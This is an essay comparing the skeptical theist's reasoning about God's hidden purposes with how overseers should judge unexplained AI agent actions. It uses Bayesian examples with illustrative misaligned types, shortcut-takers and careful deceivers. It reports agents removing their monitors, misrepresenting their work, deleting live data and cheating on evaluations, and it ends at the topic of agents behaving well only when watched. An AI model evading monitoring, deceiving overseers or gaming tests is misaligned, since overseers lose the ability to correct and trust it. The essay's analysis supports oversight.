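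Even grandmasters can't always predict a chess program's moves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early case of "Vingean uncertainty". When a system is better than you at something, you may know its goal and still be unable to predict its next action, and the difficulty grows as the system improves. Overseers of capable AI agents should therefore expect some good actions that they can't explain. An overseer who takes every such action as a sign of bad aims will often accuse a well-meaning system.

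### What the analogies assume

Skeptical theists make several comparisons of this kind. Wykstra, who compares God to the parent of a young infant, adds that wiser and more capable parents plan further ahead, so more of what they do is for a future the child can't yet imagine. William Alston preferred examples about adults, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. A first-year physics student can't see why a theorist drew her conclusions about quantum phenomena, and someone with no training in painting can't see why Picasso arranged the figures in *Guernica* as he did. Neither should conclude that there was no good reason.

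In all these cases we have grounds to expect a good reason before we look for one. Kasparov had a long record of winning, most parents love their children, and other physicists have checked the theorist's work. Suppose instead that the beginner plays a stranger in a park, who gives away his queen on the fifth move. He may have seen a winning combination, he may be a beginner himself, or he may be losing on purpose so that she will agree to play the next game for money. Her ignorance of chess gives her no reason to favor any of these explanations. The overseer of a new AI system usually has more to go on than she does, but nothing like Kasparov's record.

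Rowe objected to the chess analogy for a different reason. He agreed that we can't expect to know all the goods God knows. But Kasparov has a good reason to hide his plan during a match, whereas God "isn't playing chess with our lives". Understanding why God permits a terrible evil would help people bear it, so a loving God would have a strong reason to tell them. A coding agent has even less excuse for silence, since it works for the people it puzzles and can usually leave a note in the code. Overseers would still have to decide whether to believe the note.

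### CORNEA applied to AI

An office worker on the twentieth floor can't conclude that there are no caterpillars on the flowers in the garden below just because she sees none. She wouldn't see them if they were there, so her inference fails Wykstra's test, CORNEA.

Whether an inference about an AI passes the test depends on the action. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor was copying code, a job engineers understand. If the monitor had been crashing the program, for example, an engineer reading the code and the error messages would probably have found out. If she finds no good reason for the removal, her inference that there was none may well pass. By contrast, a system that schedules ships for a large port might keep a berth empty for two days while vessels wait offshore. It may have weighed thousands of facts about tides, crews and cargo that nobody has time to read. If the harbour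 master sees no good reason for the empty berth, his inference that there is none probably fails, even if he is as competent as the engineer.

An overseer can also look harder for an AI's reasons by reading more of the logs, calling in a specialist or searching for another week. Skeptical theists think that no amount of searching would make us likely to find God's reasons. *Artificial intelligence and the alienness of God* (2025) argues that a very powerful AI wouldn't help us find them either, because its workings would also be opaque to us. An overseer who asks one AI to explain another has a milder form of this problem. The explanation may be correct, and parts of it may be easy to check, but for the rest she needs grounds for trusting the AI that gave it.

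With enough past cases, she can estimate how often her team misses a good reason. She would take odd-looking actions that turned out to be justified and count how many of the justifications the team found in its first search. This would overstate the team's success rate, because the cases would not include reasons that nobody ever found. It would still give her a lower limit on how often the team misses good reasons, and nobody has such a limit for how often people miss God's reasons.

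### Weak evidence and no evidence

Suppose that when an action has a good reason, the team misses it 80% of the time. The inference from "we found no reason" to "there is none" then fails CORNEA, which requires a figure below one half. But the failed search is still some evidence that there was no good reason. The team was certain to find none if none existed (ignoring the chance that it would accept a false one), and 80% likely to find none if one did. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1 in favour of "no reason". Someone who began with even odds should now put the probability that there was no good reason at about 0.56.

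At CORNEA's limit, where the team misses half of all good reasons, the ratio is 2 and even odds become a probability of 0.67. Wykstra and Perrine had in mind a jump from suspended judgement to belief, which is roughly a move from 0.5 to 0.99. For that, the team could miss no more than about one good reason in a hundred. The evidence has no weight only if the team would miss every good reason, as the doctor would miss every virus on his needle.

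In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, Kraay (2007) reads Rowe's central inference as a step from having no evidence of a satisfactory theodicy to having evidence that none exists. He accepts that this step succeeds only if we would probably have found such a theodicy had one existed. That condition is too strong if "evidence" includes evidence with a likelihood ratio as weak as 1.25 to 1.

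In 1984 Wykstra wrote that the suffering in the world is "not even weak evidence" against theism. Climenhaga notes in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts* that by 1996 Wykstra was calling this claim "reckless". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wykstra now grants that, leaving aside the evidence for God, evil counts rather significantly in favour of atheism, though not enough to justify an agnostic in becoming an atheist. Other skeptical theists, including Peter van Inwagen and Michael Rea, have kept the stronger view that evil is no evidence against God at all. Some of them rely on the claim that we can't assign a probability to evil given God, which raises other problems.

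Rowe's later work shows that the stronger line requires the evidence to be certain even if God exists. Suppose the evidence is that no good we know of would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering. Rowe points out that this is certain to be true if there is no God, because a God who doesn't exist isn't permitting anything. The evidence therefore counts against God unless it is equally certain if God exists. Rowe thinks its probability in that case is below one half, since a good God would either tell us his reasons or at least comfort us. Bergmann replies that God's silence may also serve some good we don't know of. That is a fair answer to Rowe's estimate, but it gives no reason to put the probability at exactly 1.

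Evidence can also favour one hypothesis over another without any search for reasons. The philosopher Paul Draper compares theism with a "hypothesis of indifference", on which no benevolent or malevolent being is responsible for the condition of creatures that can feel. He imagines two aliens watching life evolve on Earth. They have seen that most plants die young when the first animals that feel pain appear. Natty, who accepts the hypothesis of indifference, predicts that these animals will fare about as badly as the plants did. Theo, who believes in God, is less sure, because God might well take more care of animals that feel pain than of plants. The animals fare as badly as Natty predicted, so the observation favours her hypothesis, whether or not anyone could have recognised God's reasons.

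Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, concede that skeptical theism seems to leave theism more exposed to Draper's argument, because if we can't follow God's purposes, we can't predict what his world would be like. They answer partly that Draper needs far more detailed data about good and evil than he has given. An AI's overseer can use Draper's method more easily. She can compare how strongly each hypothesis about her system would have led her to expect the action. To do this she needs to specify the rival hypotheses, and "the system is misaligned" is too vague.

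### From a bad action to a bad agent

The 1.25 to 1 figure was about the action, not the system's alignment. Even if the overseer became certain that there was no good reason for an action, an aligned system might have taken it by mistake, as the PocketOS agent apparently did when it deleted the company's live data.

Instructions for grading AI systems now distinguish knowing harm from mistakes. In one test in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an AI can cause a person's death by submitting an override code that stops a call for help. The grader must count this as harmful only if the AI understood what the code would do. If the AI thought the code would send help, the grader must mark the action as not harmful, whatever the outcome. This makes sense for a test of character, but a hospital would want to know about mistakes as well as knowing harm.

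*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Its graders read an agent's written reasoning to judge whether the agent intended the harm or caused it by accident while trying to do something innocent. They set the accidents aside because a more capable agent would have fewer of them, but greater capability would not stop an agent from planning harm.

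*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which looked for agents that misrepresent their work, offers a useful way to tell error from invention. An agent that misreads a test log and reports success has made an error. If it reports a test result when it never ran a test and nothing in the record could have suggested one, the graders treat the report as fabricated. The engineer could apply this to the missing monitor by checking the record for anything that might have led the agent to believe it had left the tool in place. If she finds nothing, an honest mistake becomes a less likely explanation of what the agent told the programmer.

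Mistakes also tend to be erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times and split their errors into bias and variance. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has high bias, and one whose wrong answers are scattered has high variance. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Within one model family, the bigger models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, more erratic on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect some failures of future systems to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

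A model's consistency is only a rough guide to its aims. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times probably has a false belief about chemistry. Still, the results are a good reason for the calculation to include mistakes as a separate possibility, even for capable systems.

### Two kinds of misaligned system

A misaligned AI might misbehave openly or take great care to hide it. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research distinguishes several types, including "reward-seekers", which want whatever training rewarded, and "schemers", which pursue aims of their own and hide them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that either type might try to take power from humans once it was capable enough. How much one unexplained action shows depends mostly on how likely each type is to do something that looks bad. Two simplified types are enough to show why.

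- An open shortcut-taker wants to finish its task or get a good score, and takes improper shortcuts without much effort to hide them. It might delete a failing test, for example, or switch off a tool that slows it down.
- A careful deceiver has aims its overseers would reject and avoids doing anything that would make them suspicious.

Let *E* be the event that on a given task the system does something that looks harmful or pointless and that careful people can't explain. The probability of *E* if the system is misaligned is an average over the two types, weighted by how likely each is:

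Pr(*E* | misaligned) = Pr(shortcut-taker | misaligned) × Pr(*E* | shortcut-taker) + Pr(deceiver | misaligned) × Pr(*E* | deceiver).

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. An aligned system produces *E* on 2% of tasks, half the time for a good reason that nobody finds and half the time by honest mistake. A shortcut-taker produces *E* on 10% of tasks, and a careful deceiver on 0.5%. Two overseers, Ana and Ben, each start with a probability of 0.9 that their system is aligned. Ana thinks a misaligned system would probably be a shortcut-taker, while Ben thinks it would probably be a deceiver.

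| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| If misaligned, probability of a shortcut-taker | 90% | 10% |
| If misaligned, probability of a deceiver | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of *E* if misaligned | 9.05% | 1.45% |
| Likelihood ratio for alignment | 2/9.05 = 0.22 | 2/1.45 = 1.38 |
| Probability of alignment before *E* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of alignment after *E* | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Ana and Ben saw the same action, began with the same trust and reasoned correctly, yet Ana now trusts her system less and Ben trusts his more. Ben had mainly worried about a deceiver, which would be careful never to look bad, so an action that looked bad lowered his probability of a deceiver from 9% to about 2%. His probability of a shortcut-taker rose from 1% to 5%, but the combined probability of the two still fell from 10% to about 7%.

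The likelihood ratio does not depend on the overall prior for alignment. It would still have been 0.22 if Ana had started at 0.5 and ended at 0.18, or started at 0.99 and ended at 0.96. It does depend on how she expects a misaligned system to behave. With these numbers, *E* counts against alignment if shortcut-takers make up more than about 16% of the misaligned possibilities, and in favour of it if they make up less.

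In Rowe's version of the argument from evil, finding no good that justifies God in permitting the fawn's suffering can't raise the probability that God exists, because if there is no God, it is certain that no good we know of does so. With an AI, the alternative to an aligned agent is another kind of agent, which may be less likely than an aligned one to do anything strange, so a strange action could raise the probability that the AI is aligned.

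Even Ben has little reason to think the action itself was good. If we assume that misaligned systems have no good reasons for such actions, the probability that this one had a good reason is about 0.46 for Ben and 0.33 for Ana. Ana's remaining probability is split almost equally between an honest mistake and a shortcut. She would be wrong to assume either that the system was malicious or that it knew best. An overseer can therefore reasonably trust a system and still want to undo what it did.

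### How far to trust the example

Ben's result is fragile because it relies on deceivers doing strange things less often than aligned systems do, and a deceiver can make honest mistakes too. Suppose it makes them on 1% of tasks, just like an aligned system, and gives itself away on another 0.5%. The ratio for alignment is then 0.85, and Ben's probability falls slightly, from 0.9 to 0.88. The original result requires a deceiver to check its work unusually well or avoid even justified actions that might look odd. A sufficiently capable deceiver might do both, since it loses more by attracting attention. But an overseer shouldn't treat an unexplained action as evidence of alignment unless she has reason to think the deceivers she has in mind behave this way.

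Most evidence about current systems also puts their overseers closer to Ana. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that aim at apparent success, and attributes this mainly to training that rewards work for looking good on tasks that are hard to check. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* predicts that people will notice this sort of misalignment, at least at first. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that, in a public collection of real coding sessions, agents seriously weakened the checks on their work in 1.9% of sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in 1.8%. These rates cover misconduct that a grader could recognise, not actions that nobody can explain, but they suggest that an illustrative figure of a few percent is not absurd.

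A larger survey found many more cases but has the same limitation. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but also counted incidents with only one of those two elements, such as an agent openly disregarding an instruction. Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold.

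This collection includes only incidents that a user noticed and thought worth posting, so successful deceivers would rarely appear in it. If nearly all known cases are clumsy, that is partly because people find the clumsy ones, so Ana can't learn from the survey how many misaligned systems are deceivers. Her 90% has to rest partly on an account of what training tends to produce, and that account may change as systems become better at concealment and at behaving well when watched.

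Making a hypothesis more specific can't make it more probable, even if the specific version predicts the evidence better. Someone who wants to keep trusting a system might suppose that it is aligned and had a hidden good reason to remove the monitor. That hypothesis predicts the removal with certainty, so the removal can't count against it, but it is still no more probable than the simpler hypothesis that the system is aligned. Richard Otte has been read as defending theism in a similar way, on the grounds that many believers hold a detailed doctrine that already includes the world's evils. Draper replies that a detailed version of theism can't be more probable than theism itself, and Perrine and Wykstra agree. If the evidence makes theism improbable, the detailed version is at least as improbable.

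The same holds for Ana. Before the action, the probability that her system was aligned and would do something strange on this task for a hidden good reason was 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009. The probability that it was a shortcut-taker and would do something strange was 0.09 × 0.1, also 0.009. Since the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand and both fit what happened perfectly, she has no more reason to accept one than the other.

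### Certainty, and an agent that makes no mistakes

The action should lower Ana's confidence, however high it is at the start, as long as she leaves some room for doubt. If she begins with a probability of 0.999 that the system is aligned, she ends with about 0.995. She is still confident, but the chance that the system is misaligned has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 220.

If she starts with a probability of exactly 1, the ratio of 0.22 has no effect, because evidence can't change a probability of 1. The only explanations left to her are that the system had a good reason for the action or that it made a mistake. With the numbers above, she should give each a probability of one half.

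Someone who is equally certain of God must conclude that he had a good reason for permitting the fawn's suffering, because the probability that God made an honest mistake is zero. The theist can therefore be much more confident than the overseer that an unexplained event is for the best. But an unexplained evil can also count more heavily against theism, because the theist can't attribute it to a mistake.

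Suppose an aligned AI never made mistakes either, while the misaligned types stayed as they were. It would then produce an unexplained action on 1% of tasks instead of 2%, always for a good reason. After one such action, Ana's probability that the AI is aligned would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and Ben's would fall to 0.86 instead of rising. Hidden good reasons would have to be twice as common to restore the original results. Skeptical theists say that God's hidden reasons should be very common because he knows so much more than we do. An overseer can say the same of her system only to the extent that she has evidence it knows more than she does about the task.

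## How unexplained actions add up

Overseers usually have to judge a system on more than one strange action, and theists always have more than one evil to explain. Suppose an agent has done three things that nobody can explain, each five times as probable if the agent is bad as if it is good. Suppose also that the actions are independent, meaning that once you know whether the agent is good or bad, learning about one action doesn't change the probability of the others. The likelihood ratios then multiply, so the three actions together are 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) as probable if the agent is bad as if it is good.

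| Probability that the agent is good | High prior | Lower prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before any strange action | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| After one | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| After two | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| After three | 0.44 | 0.07 |

Someone who starts out 0.99 confident that the agent is good can reasonably dismiss the first action, because one odd case doesn't outweigh everything else she knows. But if she dismisses the second and third for the same reason, starting from 0.99 each time, she will never notice that the agent is now more likely to be bad than good.

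### Shared causes

Multiplying the full ratio for each action overstates the evidence when the actions have a common cause. Suppose the port's scheduling system leaves the same berth empty on three weekends because it has read a survey showing that silt is building up there. If it had a good reason on the first weekend, it probably has the same reason on the second. Suppose the first empty berth is five times as probable if the system is bad as if it is aligned. After that, an aligned system would repeat the action 80% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, so each repetition has a ratio of only 1.125. The three weekends then lower a 0.99 prior probability that the system is aligned to 0.94, and a 0.9 prior to 0.59. Using a ratio of five for every weekend would lower them to 0.44 and 0.07.

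A common cause can also make later actions stronger evidence of misalignment. An aligned agent that removes a monitoring tool by mistake on one job might have only its usual chance, say 2%, of doing so on the next. An agent that has learned to avoid monitoring might do it again 90% of the time. The second and third removals are then each 45 times as probable if the agent has learned to avoid monitoring. After the third, even a prior probability of 0.99 that the agent is aligned falls below 0.01. The two OpenAI incidents described earlier, three days apart, both weakened the monitoring of agents. It matters a great deal whether they had the same cause, and whether that cause was innocent, such as a badly worded instruction.

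Theists can appeal to common causes too. In *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, Simek (2025) mentions a suggestion by Joshua Seachris and Linda Zagzebski that a reason justifying God in permitting one evil could also cover similar evils. If God permits the fawn's suffering because he values a world that runs on regular laws, the next forest fire adds little to the case against him.

Without that kind of overlap, if each of ten evils independently had an even chance of being gratuitous, the probability that none of them was would be 1 in 1,024. Luis Oliveira similarly argues that if many evils are each more likely than not to be gratuitous, a large collection is good evidence that at least one is. Rowe's argument against theism requires only one gratuitous evil, whereas an AI can make several pointless mistakes and still be aligned.

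### Counting the uneventful tasks

An overseer also has to count the tasks on which nothing strange happened. In the example of Ana and Ben, an aligned system did something inexplicable on 2% of tasks and an open shortcut-taker on 10%. An uneventful task is therefore slightly more likely if the system is aligned (98% against 90%), and it takes about 57 of them to offset three strange actions. Three strange actions in ten tasks count heavily against alignment, three in 60 leave the odds between an aligned system and a shortcut-taker about where they started, and three in 1,000 count heavily in favour of the aligned system. Uneventful tasks don't help rule out a careful deceiver, which would behave well on nearly every task.

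Nobody has a count like this for God. Draper's argument uses the world's whole mixture of good and evil, but Perrine and Wykstra complain that nobody has measured it. They imagine an *Encyclopedia of Good and Evil* with entries on the first Woodstock festival and the bombing of Dresden, and with the percentages of baby ants and of fawns that die before their prime. They say the data Draper offers would fill a paragraph or two of it. A company's logs of its agents' actions are much closer to such an encyclopedia, although somebody still has to decide which actions to count as strange.

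### Evidence that eliminates versions of a hypothesis

Draper's two alien observers, Natty and Theo, keep watching life evolve after the first animals appear. According to Draper, Natty's hypothesis of indifference fits what they see at stage after stage better than Theo's theism does. If each stage were a separate piece of evidence, theism would soon become very improbable.

Perrine and Wykstra reply that theism is a family of more detailed hypotheses, and that an observation may rule out some of them without affecting the rest. Theo at first believes mainly in what they call naive theism, on which people can readily tell what God values and how that relates to the suffering he allows. When her first prediction fails, she moves to a more diffident version. She is still confident that she knows some of what God values, but she doesn't assume she knows all of it, and she is much less confident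 that she can connect it with particular evils.

In this version, Perrine and Wykstra replace the infant in Wykstra's earlier comparison with a young child. She knows that her parents love her, and she can watch her little brother while they cook, but she can't see why they let a doctor pump her stomach after she has swallowed poison.

Diffident Theo now gives more weight to the idea that God values regular laws and gradual change. She expects each new form of life to fare much as earlier ones did. Natty expects nearly the same, so later observations no longer favour Natty's view over hers.

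Perrine and Wykstra are right that later evils may count for less, but the earlier ones still lower the probability Theo should give theism. Suppose she begins with a probability of 0.48 for naive theism, 0.02 for diffident theism and 0.5 for indifference, and that what she sees at each stage has a probability of 0.8 on indifference or diffident theism and 0.1 on naive theism. The total for theism falls from 0.5 to 0.14 after one stage and 0.05 after two, then levels off at about 0.04. If she had started with 0.25 for each version of theism, the total would have levelled off at 0.33. Diffident theism can therefore keep theism reasonably probable only if it was reasonably probable beforehand.

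Perrine and Wykstra use what they call toy history to explain where that probability could come from. Around 1880, two physicists disagree about matter: Smooth thinks it is continuous, and Grain thinks it is made of tiny grains. As instruments improve, people cut matter ever more finely and can always cut where they like. Smooth predicted this and Grain was less sure, so the evidence seems to mount in Smooth's favour. Then Lord Rayleigh calculates that a film of olive oil on a pond is only about a billionth of a metre thick. Any grains must therefore be far too small for anyone to cut, so Grain should have expected all those successful cuts too.

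Rayleigh's evidence came from oil films and had nothing to do with cutting. An ad hoc version has no such independent support. In another of their examples, Wykstra is on sabbatical at the University of Notre Dame and sometimes attends a midweek Mass, so a student guesses that he is a Roman Catholic. She then learns that he takes communion every Sunday at a Christian Reformed church. To save her guess, she supposes that the Vatican has sent him on a secret mission to stir up trouble there. This would fully explain why he takes communion at that church, but it was very improbable to begin with.

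The hypothesis that a system is misaligned also has different versions. Ben mainly feared a careful deceiver, so one strange action slightly raised his trust in his system, to 0.93. If the system does two more inexplicable things, independent of the first, his trust falls to 0.78 and then to 0.42. By then he has almost ruled out a careful deceiver and mainly suspects a shortcut-taker, which he had thought unlikely.

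### What "aligned but beyond us" would have to predict

Suppose a vendor tells the harbour master that the scheduling system is aligned and can foresee consequences that he can't. This may be a serious hypothesis, or it may be an excuse that would fit anything the system did. To find out which, he should ask what the claim predicts the system will do.

We can predict very little from the mere possibility of hidden reasons. Draper points out that God is no more likely to have unknown reasons for permitting suffering than for preventing it. Similarly, an AI agent could just as easily have a hidden reason to leave its monitor in place as to remove it. Perrine and Wykstra reply that their theist revises her beliefs about God's purposes at each stage, so she can base her predictions on more than the possibility of hidden reasons. A vendor who wants to give this answer needs to record its revised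 beliefs about the AI's purposes before the AI next does something unexpected.

If the system's judgement is better than the harbour master's, its puzzling decisions should be concentrated where it has information he lacks, and fewer of them should puzzle him once he has read the same tide tables and cargo lists. Ships should wait less in the weeks when the port follows the system than in comparable weeks when he overrules it. He should learn some of the reasons afterwards, as when a ship arrives two days early and needs the empty berth. And the puzzling decisions shouldn't tend to give the system more access or less supervision. The OpenAI agent that removed its monitor does badly on the first and last of these tests, because it was doing a job engineers understand and the strange step made it harder to supervise.

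The vendor should also say what would count against the hypothesis. Critics of skeptical theism object that if God's purposes are hidden enough, no evil could count against him, not even a universe in which every creature suffered intensely forever. In their 2017 essay *Skeptical Theism*, Perrine and Wykstra reply that most of us aren't qualified to second-guess how the president of a large state university manages its budget, but we could still call it irresponsible to abolish the chemistry department and turn its laboratories into video arcades.

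Bergmann adds that a theist can hold that a good God would never create a world in which every creature that can feel has a bad life on balance. Perrine and Wykstra accept this, but note that the theist's scepticism mustn't undermine her reasons for holding that principle. The vendor needs a similar list of things an aligned scheduler would not do, including lying to the harbour master about where the ships are.

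### When nobody can say what a good agent would do

Some skeptical theists prefer not to predict anything. The philosopher Wes Morriston poses a problem for them that closely resembles the one an AI's overseer faces. He assumes that the universe has a creator with the greatest possible power and knowledge, and asks whether that creator is benevolent, malicious or indifferent. He argues that the world's mixture of good and bad is much more probable if the creator is indifferent than if it is benevolent.

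In *Skeptical Theism and Morriston’s Humean Argument from Evil*, Perrine replies with a story about a widget factory. Patricia is lost in the factory and sees what look like red widgets, so she concludes that she is in a room that makes red widgets. Then she hears over the intercom that some percentage of the rooms that make white widgets bathe them in red light, but static drowns out the number. She can no longer say that what she sees is much more probable in a red-widget room than in a white-widget room. Similarly, if we don't know how much of theism's probability belongs to versions that predict a world like ours, we can't say that our world is strong evidence for indifference over theism.

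Patricia hasn't gained any reason to think that the widgets are white. What she sees is at least as probable in a room with red widgets, whatever the missing number is. She could also find out by walking down to the conveyor belt, since the light makes people mistake the color only at a distance. An overseer can often check an AI more closely in a similar way.

Peter van Inwagen and Michael Bergmann hold that we can't assign a probability to the world's evils if God exists, except to say that it lies between 0 and 1. If so, nobody can show that evil is evidence against God. Climenhaga argues that theists then can't say that God probably exists.

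He supposes that before anyone takes evil into account, the probability that God exists is 0.9, and that the evils we observe have a probability of 0.1 if there is no God. If they had a probability of 1 in 1,000 given God, Bayes' rule would bring the probability of God down to about 0.08. But the skeptical theist says that the figure could be anything. At best it is 1, and the probability of God after the evidence of evil is

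0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.9 / 0.91 ≈ 0.989.

At worst it is 0, and so is the probability of God. Someone who can't narrow down the first figure can therefore only say that the probability of God is between 0 and about 0.989.

Further evidence can raise or lower the top of this range but can't raise the bottom, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Insisting that God and evil are at least logically compatible doesn't help much, since the probability could still be arbitrarily close to zero. Climenhaga imagines someone who prays for a sign and sees the stars rearrange to spell the Nicene Creed. On the view he is criticising, she still couldn't say that God probably exists, because her total evidence would include the world's evils.

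One reply is that we can sometimes know a probability without knowing the figures that go into it. You know that a fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads, even if you don't know the probability that it will land heads and then land heads on exactly 53 of the next 100 tosses. But Climenhaga thinks the probability of an explanation depends on how well it predicts what it explains. God is supposed to explain the world, so on this view the probability that God exists depends on how well his existence predicts the world.

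Knowing how two probabilities compare can also be enough. Nobody needs to work out how likely a man was to tie his left shoe first this morning, because God's existence makes no difference to it. To treat evil the same way, a skeptical theist would have to say that it is about as probable if God exists as if he doesn't. Van Inwagen and Bergmann say that nobody can make that comparison.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but Climenhaga's further conclusion, that these skeptical theists should be agnostics, depends on his view that a rational belief must respond to how well the evidence supports it. Someone might instead hold that you may believe in God as long as, for all you know, his existence is highly probable. Climenhaga answers that an atheist could use the same rule to justify disbelief. The rule would even allow you to believe that a meteorite will kill most of humanity tomorrow,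 since, for all you know, God is certain to permit it.

His argument doesn't apply to skeptical theists who never called the probability unassignable, and he thinks Perrine and Wykstra are probably among them. He suggests a milder claim for the rest, that our ignorance should make us rate evil as less improbable given God than we otherwise would.

An overseer who says that nobody can know what an aligned AI would do has the same problem. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.9 that her system is aligned, and thinks a misaligned system would have had a 0.1 probability of producing its strange record. If she can't say how probable the record is for an aligned system, the probability that hers is aligned could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.989, and no later audit can raise the lower bound. She can't justifiably call the system either aligned or misaligned. She also can't say that an aligned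 system would be unlikely to delete all her company's data tomorrow.

Complete ignorance is much less plausible about AI than about God, because overseers know something about what they would endorse on reflection. They would rarely endorse an agent lying to its programmer about a missing monitor, so an aligned agent should rarely do it. But they may not know how often an aligned system would leave a berth empty, because that depends on facts about ships and tides that they don't have.

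### From single evils to the whole collection

A skeptical theist who accepts Climenhaga's argument might concede that we can roughly estimate the probability of the world's evils as a whole, but still hold that nobody can estimate the probability of any single evil, such as the fawn's suffering. That would be enough to resist arguments like Rowe's.

Simek argues that this retreat doesn't work. The probability of a collection of evils, if God exists, is the probability of the first evil, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the last. If we know nothing about any of the factors, we know nothing about the product. He also thinks that we judge a collection by its members. A world full of brutal attacks on children seems improbable if God exists because each attack seems improbable.

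Simek considers an objection based on the paradox of the preface. An author believes every sentence in her book, yet says in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. She seems to know something about the whole book that she didn't learn from its individual sentences. Similarly, physicists can predict the overall movement of particles jostling in a liquid without knowing where any one of them will go. Simek replies that in both cases the knowledge of the whole has an independent source, which for the author is her experience of having her earlier work corrected. A theodicy could give a theist an independent source, but one good enough to support an estimate for all evils together would probably also support estimates for many of the individual evils. And a theist who is too sceptical about how God weighs his reasons may not be entitled to the theodicy at all.

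The reply seems right about theism, but an overseer often has the independent source that the theist lacks. She may know from thousands of earlier jobs that agents running on the same model delete tests in about 2% of them, even if she has no idea how likely an agent was to delete a particular test on a particular day.

### One universe and many runs

There is at most one God, and we have only one universe to judge him by. We can't examine a hundred universes with good creators and count how many contain burned fawns, or rerun the forest fire with one detail changed. God therefore has no reference class, the set of similar cases that statisticians use to estimate a probability. The world's evils are numerous, but if God exists, they are all part of one agent's record.

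The engineer with the missing monitor can restore the code and give the agent the same job 200 times. Suppose the agent removes the monitor in 120 of those runs. She then changes the monitor so that it no longer slows the program down, and in another 200 runs the agent removes it only four times. She now has good evidence that the agent was taking a shortcut. If the agent instead removes the monitor once in 400 runs, whatever she changes, a freak error becomes more plausible. She can also give the job to other capable models. If there were a good reason to remove the monitor, some of them would probably find it too.

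Two hundred runs of one model provide less evidence than the records of 200 human employees, because every copy has had the same training. If that training left a flaw that their job doesn't reveal, all 200 runs will look fine. Comparing models from different developers helps, though less if the models learned from similar data and feedback.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of this kind, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated at a rate of 4.1%. The worst rates were 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Gray Swan says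 it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tests with Nvidia, whose own models did poorly.

An overseer can turn these rates into likelihood ratios. If she didn't know whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash had done a job like those in the test, one instance of cheating would favour the hypothesis that it was Gemini 3.8 Flash by 62.8 to 0.8, or about 78 to 1. Theists and atheists have no comparable measured figure.

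### What a cheating rate leaves out

She can tell from the 78 to 1 ratio which model did the job, but not whether either model is aligned. A doctor can find out how common a symptom is among people with and without a disease, because other tests show who has it. Nobody has a set of AI systems known to be aligned, so nobody can measure how often aligned systems cheat. An overseer has to estimate that rate from what "aligned" means and how people train models.

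The measured rate of cheating also depends on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated at a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, but at 11% on CheatBench, a measure from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, where it was still the most honest model, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next best, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated at 39%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control, so a company that gives them may see less cheating than the tests measured. It is also unclear whether any of these rates hold outside tests.

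Models can be safe in one way and not in another, and a single number for "alignment" would hide such differences. In Gray Swan's test, hidden malicious instructions took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, the best result, while another Google model came last for cheating.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to read a model's reasoning and actions during a test and mark any step that broke the rules. The monitor can overlook cheating, so the institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. The American standards agency NIST says its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about how any model behaves. These rates, like the earlier figures for coding agents, leave out actions that nobody can explain, such as the empty berth.

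Rare actions are especially hard to catch in testing. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 jobs, a tester needs about 30,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 300 jobs, the chance is about 3%.

A rate also doesn't measure how much harm each case does. Copying an answer from a hidden key and deleting a company's live data could each count as one case. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find ways of cheating that do more damage and are harder to detect.

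## Why good conduct counts for less when the agent may know it is watched

An overseer who counts uneventful tasks in an agent's favour assumes that the agent would have behaved much the same if nobody had been watching. Health inspectors can't assume this about restaurants, because a kitchen that is spotless on the day of an announced visit may be filthy a week later. An AI that can recognise a test could likewise behave well only when it thinks it is being tested.

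### The treacherous turn

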